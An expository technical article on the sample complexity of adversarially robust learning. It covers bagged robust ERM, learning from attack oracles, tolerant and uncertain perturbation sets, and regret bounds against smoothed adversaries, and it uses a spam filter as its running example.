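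In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently, published a proof that uses a different resampling scheme and also found the optimal rate for the agnostic setting. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex to develop several of his ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri report that their main ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

### A counting proof of the realizable bound

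Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples kept. In its exact form, it runs RERM on all 2ᵐ subsets of the m training examples and predicts by a vote of the 2ᵐ resulting classifiers.

The proof counts leave-one-out errors. Suppose some classifier in H makes no robust errors on a sample of m examples. Let q be the number of these examples on which the vote built from the other m − 1 makes a robust error. The claim is that q is at most 60d for every m, whatever perturbations U allows.

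For each example i of the q where the vote fails, we fix one permitted version zᵢ that the vote gets wrong and call it the witness. The vote is taken over the classifiers from the subsets that omit example i, which are exactly half of all subsets. At least half of these classifiers are wrong at zᵢ, so at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ classifiers are wrong at each witness.

It follows that a classifier is wrong, on average, at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. At least one classifier in sixteen must then be wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses, because otherwise the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

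The next step uses the VC dimension. The witnesses are a fixed list of q points, so by Sauer's bound H can label them in at most (eq/d)ᵈ different ways when q is at least d. The 2ᵐ/16 or more classifiers with many errors therefore share few patterns of errors, and some single pattern must come from at least

2ᵐ / (16 (eq/d)ᵈ)

different subsets.

But the number of subsets that can produce this pattern is small. A classifier that is wrong at zᵢ cannot have had example i in its training subset, because RERM would then have made it right on all of U(xᵢ). Every subset behind the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2 to the power m − q/5 subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

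2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger d when q is at least 60d.

The calculation does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. The attacker affects it only through the list of witnesses, and the number of labellings of a fixed list can be bounded using only the VC dimension d. In the round-by-round game, the inputs form a tree instead of a list, so a count based on d no longer limits the number of mistakes.

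Because the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, a fresh test example is statistically equivalent to a training example removed at random. The bound on q therefore implies that the expected robust error after training on m examples is at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10 and 6,000 training examples, the bound is just under 0.1.

The constant 60 is loose. For d = 10, solving the inequality directly gives q below 350, so about 3,500 examples are enough for the same guarantee. The lower bound for ordinary PAC learning is of order d/ε, which is 100 examples here, ignoring the constant factor.

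Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ by building a separate vote from the first t examples for each t between m/4 and m − 1, and then taking a majority over these votes. The robust error is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. No method can improve on this bound for all perturbation maps, because U may allow no change, which makes the problem ordinary PAC learning.

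### When no classifier is perfectly robust

The counting proof requires RERM to be right on every training example. In the agnostic setting, RERM can be wrong on some of them, so an error at a witness no longer shows that the subset omitted the example. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare average errors instead.

Let r be the number of robust errors that the best classifier in H makes on the whole sample. A random subset keeps half of those errors on average, and RERM does at least as well on the subset as that classifier. RERM's output is therefore wrong at no more than r/2 witnesses of kept examples on average. It may be wrong more often at witnesses of omitted examples, but the excess is limited by how well classifiers in H can match the coin flips that decided which examples to keep. With m examples, this adds at most on the order of √(dm) errors.

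A simple majority vote would weaken this result. The vote can be wrong when only half of the classifiers are, so the error bound would contain 2r instead of r. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compute the share of classifiers that vote for label 1, and use a held-out third of the data to choose the threshold this share must reach for the learner to output 1.

Choosing this threshold is the same problem as choosing a robust cut-off for the mail filter, with the share of votes in place of the score. If R* is the lowest robust error in H, the final classifier has robust error of at most

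R* + C ( √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. This gives the ordinary agnostic sample size, and fewer examples are enough when R* is small. With d = 10, m = 6,000 and R* = 1%, and leaving out C and the δ terms, the excess over R* is about 0.006. A bound of √(d/m) would give 0.041. Montasser also covers the agnostic setting, with a boosting step that adds logarithmic factors to the bound.

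In the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, but it can need many more on particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and others on data from two spherical Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least order √n/log n. This is consistent with the worst-case bound, which already allows for order n examples because linear classifiers in n dimensions have VC dimension d = n + 1.

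### The number of RERM calls

With 6,000 examples, exact binomial bagging would need 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ runs of RERM, but running RERM on a random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote. The selection has to approximate the vote at every possible input at once, because the attacker will look for an input where the approximation fails. This is a uniform convergence problem in which the classifiers are the sample and the inputs act as the hypothesis class, so the number of subsets needed depends on d*.

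Montasser needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls in total, and Hanneke and Shaeiri need on the order of d* + log(m/δ) for each of their votes. Both are far below the 2019 learner's mᵈ, which is about 6 × 10³⁷ for d = 10 and 6,000 examples. The calls can also run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting can start only after the previous one finishes.

Ordinary PAC learning needs only three ERM calls to achieve the optimal rate, by taking a majority vote of three classifiers, each trained on its own part of the data. Montasser proved that robust learning cannot, in general, be done with so few calls. For every d and every sample size, he constructs a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1. For any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to RERM, the family contains a class on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, 2,046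 calls can therefore be too few, however large the sample.

In these classes, every input has a default label and a list of at most 2ᵈ − 1 exceptions, which are the classifiers that give it the opposite label. Suppose RERM has returned d* − 1 classifiers, and split them into two halves, A and B, of 2ᵈ − 1 each. One input, u, has default label 1 and exceptions A. Another, v, has default label 0 and exceptions B. Every returned classifier then gives u and v the same label, which is 0 for those in A and 1 for those in B.

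Every other classifier in H labels u as 1 and v as 0, including the one with zero robust error. The class is so large that RERM is very unlikely to return that classifier. The domain consists of many blocks, each with its own copies of u and v in a random arrangement, and most blocks never appear in training. When the attacker presents u or v from an unseen block, the learner can only guess.

The theorem applies only to learners that access H solely through RERM. A learner with a full description of H might avoid the limit, because it could compute things that cannot be obtained from RERM. The limit is also harmless for many common classes. Montasser notes that d* equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations. A single RERM call may then be the harder part, since adversarial training only approximates RERM for neural networks.

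Bagging normally produces a classifier outside H, but some classes allow a proper version. For example, a majority vote over an odd number of mail filters equals the filter with the median cut-off. Hanneke and Shaeiri generalize this with the projection number of H, the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. For cut-offs, k is 2. If k is finite, a proper robust learner exists, and it needs order (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting.

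### What remains open for a given class and perturbation map

The bound of order d/ε is the best that holds for all perturbation maps, but far fewer examples may be enough for a particular pair of H and U. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give the extreme case of an attacker who can replace any input with any other. The only useful classifiers are then "always 0" and "always 1", and in the realizable setting the learner can tell which is right from one example, even if H contains every possible classifier and d is infinite. In a milder case, the attacker can change all but p features of an input with infinitely many features. Linear classifiers through the origin have infinite d on such inputs, but the learner can ignore the features the attacker can change and needs only order p examples.

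Montasser and colleagues use a graph to measure how difficult learning is for a specific pair of class H and attacker. Its nodes are all data sets of size n that some classifier in H labels robustly. An edge joins two data sets that differ in exactly one example, if the two differing examples have opposite labels and the attacker could turn both into the same input. A learner that sees this input cannot tell which example it came from, so whichever label it predicts will be wrong for one of the two data sets. A good learner chooses its predictions so that no data set gets too many of these errors.

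A dimension derived from this graph is finite exactly when the pair is robustly learnable. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is this dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 paper conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times d, and Montasser has since proved it.

However, the graph may have infinitely many nodes, which makes the dimension much harder to work with than d. A simpler quantity from 2019, the robust shattering dimension, counts points that the attacker could reach from an input of either label, where H can robustly realize every combination of those labels. It gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed, but Montasser and colleagues could not establish whether a finite value is enough for learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri list finding an exact formula for a given pair as an open problem, and note that another conjecture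 from the 2022 paper proposes one.

RERM, and therefore bagging, needs to know U(x) only for the training inputs, but a method for arbitrary pairs needs to know more about U. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with infinite d on which every learner that knows U only on the training inputs fails for some U. For each whole number n, the class has one input that always gets label 1, one that always gets label 0, and an ambiguous input that can get either. U lets the attacker turn exactly one of the two clear inputs into the ambiguous one. A learner that knows all of U can label every ambiguous input correctly without any data. A learner that knows U only on its training inputs has to guess for every n missing from its training data, and its expected robust error is at least 1/6. The 2026 theorems rule out such failures when d is finite.

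### Easier versions of the problem

Before 2026, researchers who wanted bounds without the exponential factor weakened either the guarantee or the attacker. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, weakened the guarantee. The attacker can move a test input up to a distance r, but the learner is compared with the best classifier in H against a slightly stronger attacker, who can move the input up to (1 + γ)r.

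They used the tolerance γ to analyse "perturb-and-smooth" methods, which train on randomly perturbed inputs and average the predictions around each test input. Such methods can fail without tolerance. With it, one variant learns every class from order

d (1 + 1/γ)^O(D) / ε

examples, where D is the doubling dimension of the space, which for ordinary p-dimensional space is of order p. A more complicated method in the same paper needs a number of examples that grows only linearly in D and d.

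*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* gave the best tolerant bound before 2026. In p dimensions, it is of order d(log d + p log(1 + 1/γ))/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For a colour image with 150,528 features and γ = 0.1, the term p log(1 + 1/γ) is about 361,000. Montasser removed this term, so the new bound depends on neither p nor γ.

The new bounds also compare the learner with a benchmark that allows larger perturbations, which can make the guarantee much weaker. For example, suppose half of all mail is spam with a score of 0.555 and half is legitimate with a score of 0.445. If the spammer can shift scores by 0.05, a cut-off of 0.5 makes no robust errors. With γ = 0.2, the tolerant benchmark allows shifts of 0.06, and no cut-off is robust on both kinds of mail. The best robust error under this benchmark is 50%, so the tolerant guarantee is no better than random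 guessing, even though a cut-off with zero robust error exists for shifts of 0.05.

Tolerance may still help find simpler classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the 2025 learners as "almost proper", although the same work showed that a fully proper learner is impossible in general, even for d = 1. With tolerance, a single run of a modified RERM can also succeed if the class and the perturbation sets satisfy certain geometric conditions, the main subject of *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022).

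That paper also gives a short argument for attackers with at most k options per input, i.e. |U(x)| ≤ k. In this case, m training inputs have at most km permitted versions. By Sauer's bound, H can label these in at most (ekm/d)ᵈ ways, so the robust errors on the m inputs have at most that many patterns. Shattering them requires 2ᵐ patterns, so the VC dimension of the robust error is at most of order d log(dk). Uniform convergence therefore holds, so one run of RERM is enough.

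Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour had obtained a sample size of order d log(k)/ε for this case, up to further logarithmic factors. Bagging removes the factor log k, but it requires order d* RERM calls and produces an improper classifier. Proper learners cannot always avoid the factor. In the construction where they all fail, the number of weak points in each perturbation set grows exponentially with m, so the sample size at which they still fail grows like log k.

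Whether the improvement matters in practice depends on k. If a spammer can choose among a million variants of each message, the natural logarithm of k is about 14, and a single RERM run with more data may be the easier option. If an attacker can shift each of the 150,528 values in an image by up to 8 levels in either direction, that logarithm is about 426,000.

The table compares the realizable bounds, without constants, the dependence on δ and minor logarithmic factors.

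| Method | Permitted attacks | Examples needed | Output in H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, 2019 | Any known U | d·d*/ε | No |
| Bagged RERMs, 2026 | Any known U | d/ε | Not in general |
| Single RERM | At most k versions of each input | d log(k)/ε | Yes |
| Tolerant learner, 2025 | Shifts of up to r in p dimensions, with a benchmark of (1 + γ)r | d(log d + p log(1 + 1/γ))/ε | Almost |

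## Learning when the possible perturbations are unknown

Bagging calls RERM, which requires U(x) for every training input. Often nobody can write U down. For example, a designer may want an image classifier to withstand every change that a human viewer would not notice, but no formula describes those changes. It is easier to obtain an attacker, such as a program that searches for altered inputs on which a given classifier fails.

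Clean data cannot replace this information. Suppose half of all mail is legitimate with a score of 0.2 and half is spam with a score of 0.8. If spammers can lower their scores to as low as 0.3 and legitimate scores never change, a cut-off of 0.25 has zero robust error. If instead legitimate scores can rise as high as 0.7 and spam scores never change, a cut-off of 0.75 has zero robust error. The training data are identical in both cases, but no classifier is robust in both, because a score of 0.3 must be classified as spam in the first case and as legitimate in the second.

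In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied how much information a learner needs from an attacker to close this gap. Their answer depends on the Littlestone dimension L, even though the clean examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

### Three ways to learn from an attacker

In the first model, the learner has access to a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y), and the oracle either certifies that f gives the label y to every point of U(x) or returns a point z in U(x) that f gets wrong. The learner may submit any classifier and any example, including classifiers outside H and examples outside the training set. The aim is to achieve low robust error against every perturbation U permits, using few clean examples and few queries.

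In the second model, an attacker targets a filter already in use. New messages arrive as independent draws, and the attacker, who knows the current filter, may replace each message x with a point of U(x). The learner sees only the resulting message, predicts its label, and then learns the true label and may update the filter. The learner's loss is the number of successful attacks.

The third model covers attack programs that sometimes miss a weakness. The learner can run such a program as often as it likes during training, and is again judged by how many examples and queries it uses. However, the guarantee holds only against future attacks by the same program.

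### From counterexamples to online mistakes

The simplest learner for the perfect oracle, CycleRobust, turns the oracle's answers into a round-by-round game:

1. Start an online learner that makes at most L mistakes, such as SOA, and take its current classifier.
2. Go through the m training examples in order, submitting the current classifier with each one.
3. If the oracle returns a counterexample z for an example (x, y), give (z, y) to the online learner and continue with its updated classifier.
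4. Repeat the pass until one full pass produces no counterexample, and output the current classifier.

In the realizable setting, some classifier in H correctly labels every permitted version of every training input, so the counterexamples (z, y) form a realizable sequence. Each one is a mistake by the online learner, because the oracle returns only points that the current classifier gets wrong. The oracle can therefore return at most L counterexamples, however large the perturbation sets are. At most L passes find a counterexample and one more pass finds none, so the algorithm makes at most m(L + 1) queries.

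The VC dimension d cannot replace L in this argument because each counterexample depends on the current classifier, and therefore on the earlier counterexamples. The possible sequences of counterexamples form a tree, whereas the counting proof for bagging uses a fixed list of witnesses.

CycleRobust also works on new data, because its output depends on at most L training examples, the ones that produced counterexamples. Removing any of the others would not change the output, as long as the online learner updates only after mistakes and the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. By a sample compression argument, the robust error is then at most

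2(L ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2L)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a class of 1,024 cut-offs, where L = 10, about 700 examples and at most 7,700 queries are enough for a robust error of 5% with 95% confidence.

When a live attacker targets a filter that runs SOA, every successful attack is an online mistake, so at most L attacks succeed over any number of messages. The bound still holds if the attacker changes methods or a new attacker takes over, provided some classifier in H withstands all the attacks.

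### The attacker's binary search

An example with cut-offs shows why L is unavoidable. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. Half of all mail is legitimate and originally scores 0, and the other half is spam and originally scores 1,024. The learner knows all this, so more clean data would not help. It does not know the boundary k, between 1 and 1,024, that limits the perturbations. Spam can take any score from k upwards, and legitimate mail can take any score below k. Only a cut-off at k has zero robust error, and every other classifier fails on at least half of the mail.

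The attacker can run the binary search from the unrestricted game by delaying its choice of k. Suppose the filter starts with a cut-off of 513. The attacker waits for a spam message and gives it a score of 512, which the filter lets through. This reveals only that k is at most 512. If the filter moves its cut-off to 200, more of the remaining values of k lie above the cut-off than below it, so the attacker waits for a legitimate message and raises its score to 200. The filter blocks it, which reveals that k is between 201 and 512.

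Each attack rules out at most half of the remaining values of k, so the attacker can succeed ten times before only one value is left, even though it never chooses an original message.

A perfect oracle does not let the learner find k any faster. The oracle can always return the misclassified version closest to the original score, so the learner finds out from each answer only whether k is above or below some point. For any deterministic learner, there is a k for which each answer rules out at most half of the remaining values, so the learner needs ten queries.

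Montasser and colleagues proved a general version. If H contains τ cut-offs along some ordering of τ inputs, any learner can be forced to make at least ½ log₂(τ − 1) queries or suffer that many successful attacks. The bound holds even if the learner knows the clean distribution exactly. For a class of cut-offs, the bound is of order L even though d = 1. With real-valued scores, τ is unbounded, so no fixed number of queries is enough.

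The bound is also large for linear classifiers. With 100 features of 32 bits each, we can choose weights so that the weighted sum is one long number whose digits are the features. This puts all 2³²⁰⁰ inputs in order, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 1,600 queries, although d is only 101.

For an arbitrary class, the known lower bound is much weaker. A large L guarantees only about log₂ L cut-offs, so the theorem gives a bound of order log log L. This is enough to show that a class is robustly learnable for every unknown U with a perfect attack oracle exactly when L is finite. Montasser and colleagues left open whether every class needs order L queries.

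### Fewer examples with a perfect oracle

A second learner in the 2021 paper needs only order d·d*²/ε clean examples, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on L. It runs CycleRobust in place of RERM on small subsets of the data, then combines the results by boosting, as the 2019 learner did.

Boosting also needs a list of representative perturbations, which the learner has to collect without knowing U. For each training example, the learner submits to the oracle an artificial classifier that is correct on any point that the trained classifiers label the same way as one already on the list, and wrong everywhere else. The oracle must then either return a perturbation of a new kind or certify that the list is complete. This works only if the oracle accepts arbitrary classifiers, whereas CycleRobust needs only an oracle that accepts the online learner's own outputs.

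This required on the order of 2 to the power d²d*², times L, queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Montasser pointed out in August 2026 that bagging reduces this to a polynomial in d and d*, times L. Bagging needs no list of representatives and only on the order of d* runs of RERM. CycleRobust can carry out each run with at most L + 1 queries per example.

Online learners may output classifiers outside H, so the 2021 paper used one whose outputs are majority votes of order d* members of H. This increases the number of mistakes by a constant factor. The votes have a VC dimension of order d·d*, up to a logarithmic factor. Bagging them takes order d·d*/ε examples. Multiplying the numbers of examples, runs and mistakes gives order d·d*²·L/ε queries. For d = d* = 10, without constants and logarithms, the factor in front of L falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1,000/ε.

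For some classes, d* is exponential in d, and it is still open whether a polynomial in d alone, times L, would be enough. The proof that robust learning can require d* calls to RERM does not settle this, because those calls are a different kind of query.

All of these bounds assume that some classifier in H has zero robust error. For the agnostic setting, which drops this assumption, Montasser and colleagues gave two learners. The first uses weighted majority voting and needs order L log(1/ε)/ε² examples and the square of that number of queries, but its robust error is only guaranteed to be at most twice the best in H, plus ε. If the best classifier fails on 5% of messages, the guarantee is 10% plus ε. The second comes within ε of the best robust error, and the number of examples it needs depends only on d and d*. However, it searches all 2ᵐ subsets of the training data for the largest one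 that a classifier in H can fit robustly, so it may need 2ᵐ·L queries.

### Attack programs that miss weaknesses

Practical attack programs are rarely perfect oracles. For example, projected gradient descent, a standard attack on neural networks, repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, but it can miss errors.

The learner for this model attacks each new training example once and updates its classifier after every successful attack. It outputs a classifier once it has survived enough attacks in a row. In the realizable setting there are at most L updates, so one of at most L + 1 classifiers must eventually survive. With L = 10, surviving 108 attacks in a row guarantees with 95% confidence that attacks will succeed on at most 5% of future messages. The learner needs at most about 1,200 examples, with one attack on each. In general, the numbers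 of examples and attacks are both of order L log(L/δ)/ε.

A stronger program may succeed far more often against the same classifier. It is also unknown whether the number of examples must depend on L in this model, because the boosting method that removes this dependence relies on the perfect oracle's certificates.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) uses another definition of robustness, in which the correct label may change when the input does. The learner can query an oracle that searches for an error within a distance λ of a training input. If λ equals the real attacker's range, online mistake bounds again limit the number of queries. But if λ is even slightly smaller, for many classes no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

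The table gives the realizable bounds, without constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

| Access to U | Clean examples | Queries or successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| U known, bagged RERMs | d/ε | None |
| Perfect oracle, CycleRobust | L/ε | L²/ε queries |
| Perfect oracle, boosting (2021) | d·d*²/ε | 2 to the power d²d*², times L |
| Perfect oracle, bagging (2026) | d·d*/ε | d·d*²·L/ε queries |
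| Live attacker | None required | At most L successful attacks |
| Imperfect program | L/ε | L/ε queries |

### Partial knowledge of U

A designer who knows roughly what attacks to expect can often avoid the dependence on L. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assumed in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* that U belongs to a known family of maps. If the family is ordered from weaker to stronger attacks, a finite d is enough for learning in the realizable setting, without any queries. For example, if an attacker can shift every score by up to an unknown distance, the learner can place the cut-off halfway between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score in the training data. No other cut-off withstands larger shifts of those data. In the agnostic setting, the learner needs a perfect oracle, but the number of queries still does not depend on L.

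The order matters more than the size of the family. Suppose legitimate scores can rise by one unknown amount and spam scores can fall by another. The two shifts may leave only a very narrow range of robust cut-offs, which could be anywhere between the original scores, so the learner again faces the binary search. Lechner and colleagues proved that no learner with a perfect oracle can succeed on a family of this kind, even though d = 1. The problem becomes learnable without an oracle if the classifier may abstain on altered messages without penalty. The learner trains one cut-off against rising legitimate scores and another against falling spam scores, and abstains wherever they disagree.

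Learning can remain difficult even when U is fully known if the adversary also chooses the original messages. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies this game, in which the learner sees each original message after making its prediction. In the realizable setting, the optimal number of mistakes is the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which every node holds two inputs that the adversary can turn into the same point.

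For real-valued cut-offs and known shifts of up to 0.05, this depth is infinite. A score of 0.5 could be a legitimate message raised from 0.45 or a spam message lowered from 0.55, and the adversary can continue the binary search with such ambiguous scores. When the depth is finite but the learner knows only that U is one of N maps, Ashkezari bounds the number of mistakes by (d + 1) log₂ N, where d is the depth for the true map. For 1,000 possible maps, log₂ N is about ten.

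## Proving a regret bound against a smoothed adversary

A σ-smooth adversary chooses a distribution for each input, and that distribution may give no set more than 1/σ times its μ-measure. In 2021, Haghtalab and colleagues proved that this restriction makes every class with finite VC dimension learnable. If the learner knows μ, even an adaptive σ-smooth adversary can force a regret of order only

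√(Td ln(T/(dσ))),

up to lower-order terms. The learner replaces H with a finite set of classifiers and runs weighted voting on that set. The hard part is proving that the finite set is good enough when the adversary can react to everything that has happened so far.

### Blurred scores and a grid of cut-offs

The idea of a finite replacement goes back to a 2011 study of cut-offs by Rakhlin and colleagues. Their adversary picks a target score between 0 and 1, and then random noise, uniform on an interval of width γ, is added. Their proof divides the range of scores into at least T³ equal bins. Whatever the target, the noisy score lands in any particular bin with probability at most the bin's width divided by γ. With 10,000 rounds, γ = 0.01 and 10¹² bins, the probability that any two scores share a bin is at most 0.5%.

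If no two scores share a bin, the cut-offs at the edges of the bins can produce every labelling of the scores that real-valued cut-offs can produce. The learner therefore loses nothing by competing only with this finite grid. The resulting regret is of order

√(T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

Since γ appears only inside a logarithm, reducing the noise from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the bound for 10,000 rounds by only 11%. The bound grows more slowly than T as long as ln(1/γ) does.

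Rakhlin and colleagues extended the argument to halfspaces by using small balls instead of bins. An arbitrary class, however, may have no geometry to divide up. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the 2011 work left open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against a smoothed adversary.

### A finite cover and two sources of regret

For a general class H, an ε-cover under the base measure μ can replace the grid. An ε-cover is a finite set of classifiers that contains, for every h in H, a proxy h′ whose labels differ from those of h on a region of μ-measure at most ε. For the mail filter with uniform μ, evenly spaced cut-offs form a cover. David Haussler proved in 1995 that every class with VC dimension d has an ε-cover of at most (41/ε)ᵈ classifiers, all from the class itself.

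Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, set out the algorithm in two steps:

1. Before the first round, build an ε-cover of H under μ.
2. In every round, predict with Hedge, using the classifiers in the cover as experts.

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is the weighted voting method for finite classes. If the cover has N classifiers, Hedge's regret relative to the best of them is at most √(½ T ln N). The learner can build the cover by drawing a large sample from μ and keeping one classifier for each labelling of the sample that H can produce.

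The regret relative to all of H has a second source, because the best classifier in H may not be in the cover. Suppose h makes the fewest mistakes on the data that occurred, and let h′ be its proxy. The two can differ in their number of mistakes only in rounds where they give xₜ different labels. Write D(h) for the number of these rounds. Then

regret ≤ √(½ T ln N) + E[max D(h)],

where the maximum runs over all h in H.

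Neither term depends on how the adversary chooses the labels. Hedge's guarantee holds for every sequence of labels, and D(h) counts disagreements between two classifiers, whatever the true label is. Only the inputs therefore need to be smooth. The adversary may choose each label after seeing the randomly drawn input, but before the learner makes its random choice for that round. For example, a spammer who labels every message by coin flip makes any filter wrong about half the time, but the regret stays small because no fixed cut-off does much better.

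A smaller ε reduces the number of disagreements but enlarges the cover. The larger cover adds little to the regret bound, because ln N is at most d ln(41/ε), and halving ε raises this limit by at most 0.7d.

### Where the proof needs independence

For one fixed classifier h, each input has probability at most ε/σ of landing in the region where h and h′ disagree, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The expected number of disagreements over T rounds is therefore at most Tε/σ. But the bound has to hold for all of H at once, because the best classifier in H depends on the data, and an adaptive adversary might steer many inputs into the disagreement region of a classifier that it chooses during the game.

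Nika Haghtalab solved the problem for oblivious adversaries in a 2018 thesis. An oblivious adversary fixes all T distributions in advance, so the inputs are independent, though their distributions may differ. The usual proof of uniform convergence still works in this case. We draw a second sequence from the same distributions and, in each round, swap the two inputs if a coin lands heads. Swapping does not change the distribution of the data, so we can fix the 2T inputs and analyze only the random swaps. By Sauer's bound, classifiers in H can label these inputs in at most (2eT/d)ᵈ ways.

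The thesis proves a regret bound of order √(dT ln(T/σ)) in this way. With ε = σ/√T, each fixed classifier has at most √T disagreements on average, and the deviations from these averages are of order √(dT ln(T/σ)).

The swapping argument fails against an adaptive adversary. If a swap changes the first input, the adversary may choose a different distribution for the second. After t rounds there can be 2ᵗ different histories, each with its own next distribution. The possible inputs then form a tree, and a count based on d no longer applies.

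Uniform convergence can fail against such an adversary, as an example from the thesis shows. Each score is the adversary's chosen target plus random noise, uniform between −0.25 and 0.25. The adversary first chooses 0.5. If the noise on that score is negative, the adversary chooses 0.25 for every later score, and if it is positive, 0.75. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 then blocks either none of the messages or all of them, each with probability one half. The share of blocked messages therefore never approaches its expected value of one half, even though σ is as large as 0.5.

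The region in this example is large, covering half the range of scores. The regret bound requires only the weaker property that no small region of disagreement receives many inputs.

### Enclosing the small regions in finitely many sets

One way to prove this property is to find a finite list of small sets such that every region of disagreement lies inside one of them. In each round, an adaptive adversary hits any fixed set of measure ε with probability at most ε/σ. The number of hits in T rounds is therefore no larger, in distribution, than the number of heads in T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε/σ. Because the list is finite, we can bound the probability that any set on it gets too many hits by adding up the small probabilities for the individual sets.

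This method works well for the mail filter. With T = 10,000, σ = 1/1,024 and uniform μ, the spammer can aim each score at a window about 0.001 wide. We divide the range of scores into 10,240,000 cells of width σ/T and use the lower edge of each cell as the proxy for all cut-offs inside it. A cut-off and its proxy then disagree only on scores in that cell. Each cell gets at most one of the 10,000 scores on average, and adding up the probabilities shows that the fullest cell gets fewer than 11 on average. Running Hedge on the proxies adds a regret of at most about 284, so the filter's total regret is below 300. An unrestricted spammer could make the filter wrong in half of the rounds.

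In 2020, Haghtalab and colleagues used brackets to apply this idea to more general classes. A bracket is a pair of classifiers f₁ and f₂ such that f₁ never outputs 1 where f₂ outputs 0. It contains every classifier that lies between them. An ε-bracketing of H is a set of brackets that together contain all of H, where the two classifiers in each bracket differ on a set of measure at most ε. If B is the size of the smallest σ/(4√T)-bracketing of H, the regret against an adaptive adversary is of order √(T ln B).

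For halfspaces with n features, the number of brackets is at most (n/ε)^O(n), similar to the size of an ordinary cover. Haghtalab and colleagues also proved that combining k classes by intersections or unions increases the number of brackets only moderately. They used this to obtain regret bounds of order √(Td ln(1/σ)), up to factors logarithmic in T, for polytopes and for classifiers that compare a polynomial with a threshold.

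Brackets are a stronger requirement than covers, however, because a bracket has to enclose the classifier at every point, while a proxy in a cover only has to be close to it on average. Every class with finite d has finite bracketings, but for some classes their size grows arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks. The 2020 paper therefore left open whether some class with finite d is unlearnable against adaptive smooth adversaries.

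### Hiding the adversary's inputs among uniform draws

The same three researchers answered this question a year later with a coupling. A coupling generates two random processes in a single experiment, so that each process on its own has the right distribution but the two are linked. Here, one process is the adversary's sequence of inputs X₁, …, X_T. The other consists of k independent draws from μ in every round, kT draws in total. Haghtalab and colleagues constructed the experiment so that, with probability at least

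1 − T(1 − σ)ᵏ,

every one of the adversary's inputs is among the k draws of its round.

The extra draws exist only in the proof. The learner never sees them, and the adversary plays exactly as before.

The proof is simplest on a finite domain of n points with uniform μ. Suppose first that the adversary always uses the uniform distribution on some set S of σn points, which it may choose after seeing all earlier inputs and predictions. In each round, the experiment proceeds as follows:

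1. Draw Y₁, …, Yₖ independently and uniformly from the whole domain.
2. For each Yᵢ outside S, set Zᵢ = Yᵢ.
3. For each Yᵢ inside S, draw a fresh point Wᵢ uniformly from S and set Zᵢ = Wᵢ.
4. Let X be one of the points Wᵢ, picked at random. If there are none, draw X uniformly from S.

The input X has the distribution the adversary chose, because it is always a uniform draw from S. Each Zᵢ is uniform on the whole domain. It equals a given point outside S with probability 1/n, and a given point inside S with probability σ · 1/(σn) = 1/n, since Yᵢ must land in S and Wᵢ must hit that point. The Zᵢ are also independent, because each depends only on its own Yᵢ and Wᵢ.

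The input X is missing from the list Z₁, …, Zₖ only if every Yᵢ falls outside S, which happens with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Over T rounds, the probability that at least one input is missing is at most T(1 − σ)ᵏ.

The argument also works for an adaptive adversary because the Zᵢ have the same distribution for every S. The adversary can use the whole history to choose S, and S affects which Zᵢ becomes the input. But conditional on that history, the new list is still k independent uniform draws. The lists from all T rounds therefore contain kT independent uniform draws, even though the adversary's inputs may depend on each other.

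Other smooth distributions on a finite domain are mixtures of the uniform distributions on sets of σn points. For example, suppose there are four points and σ = 1/2. Choosing S to be {1, 2} or {1, 3} with equal probability, and then drawing a point uniformly from S, gives the four points probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. In the experiment, we can first draw S from the mixture and then continue as before.

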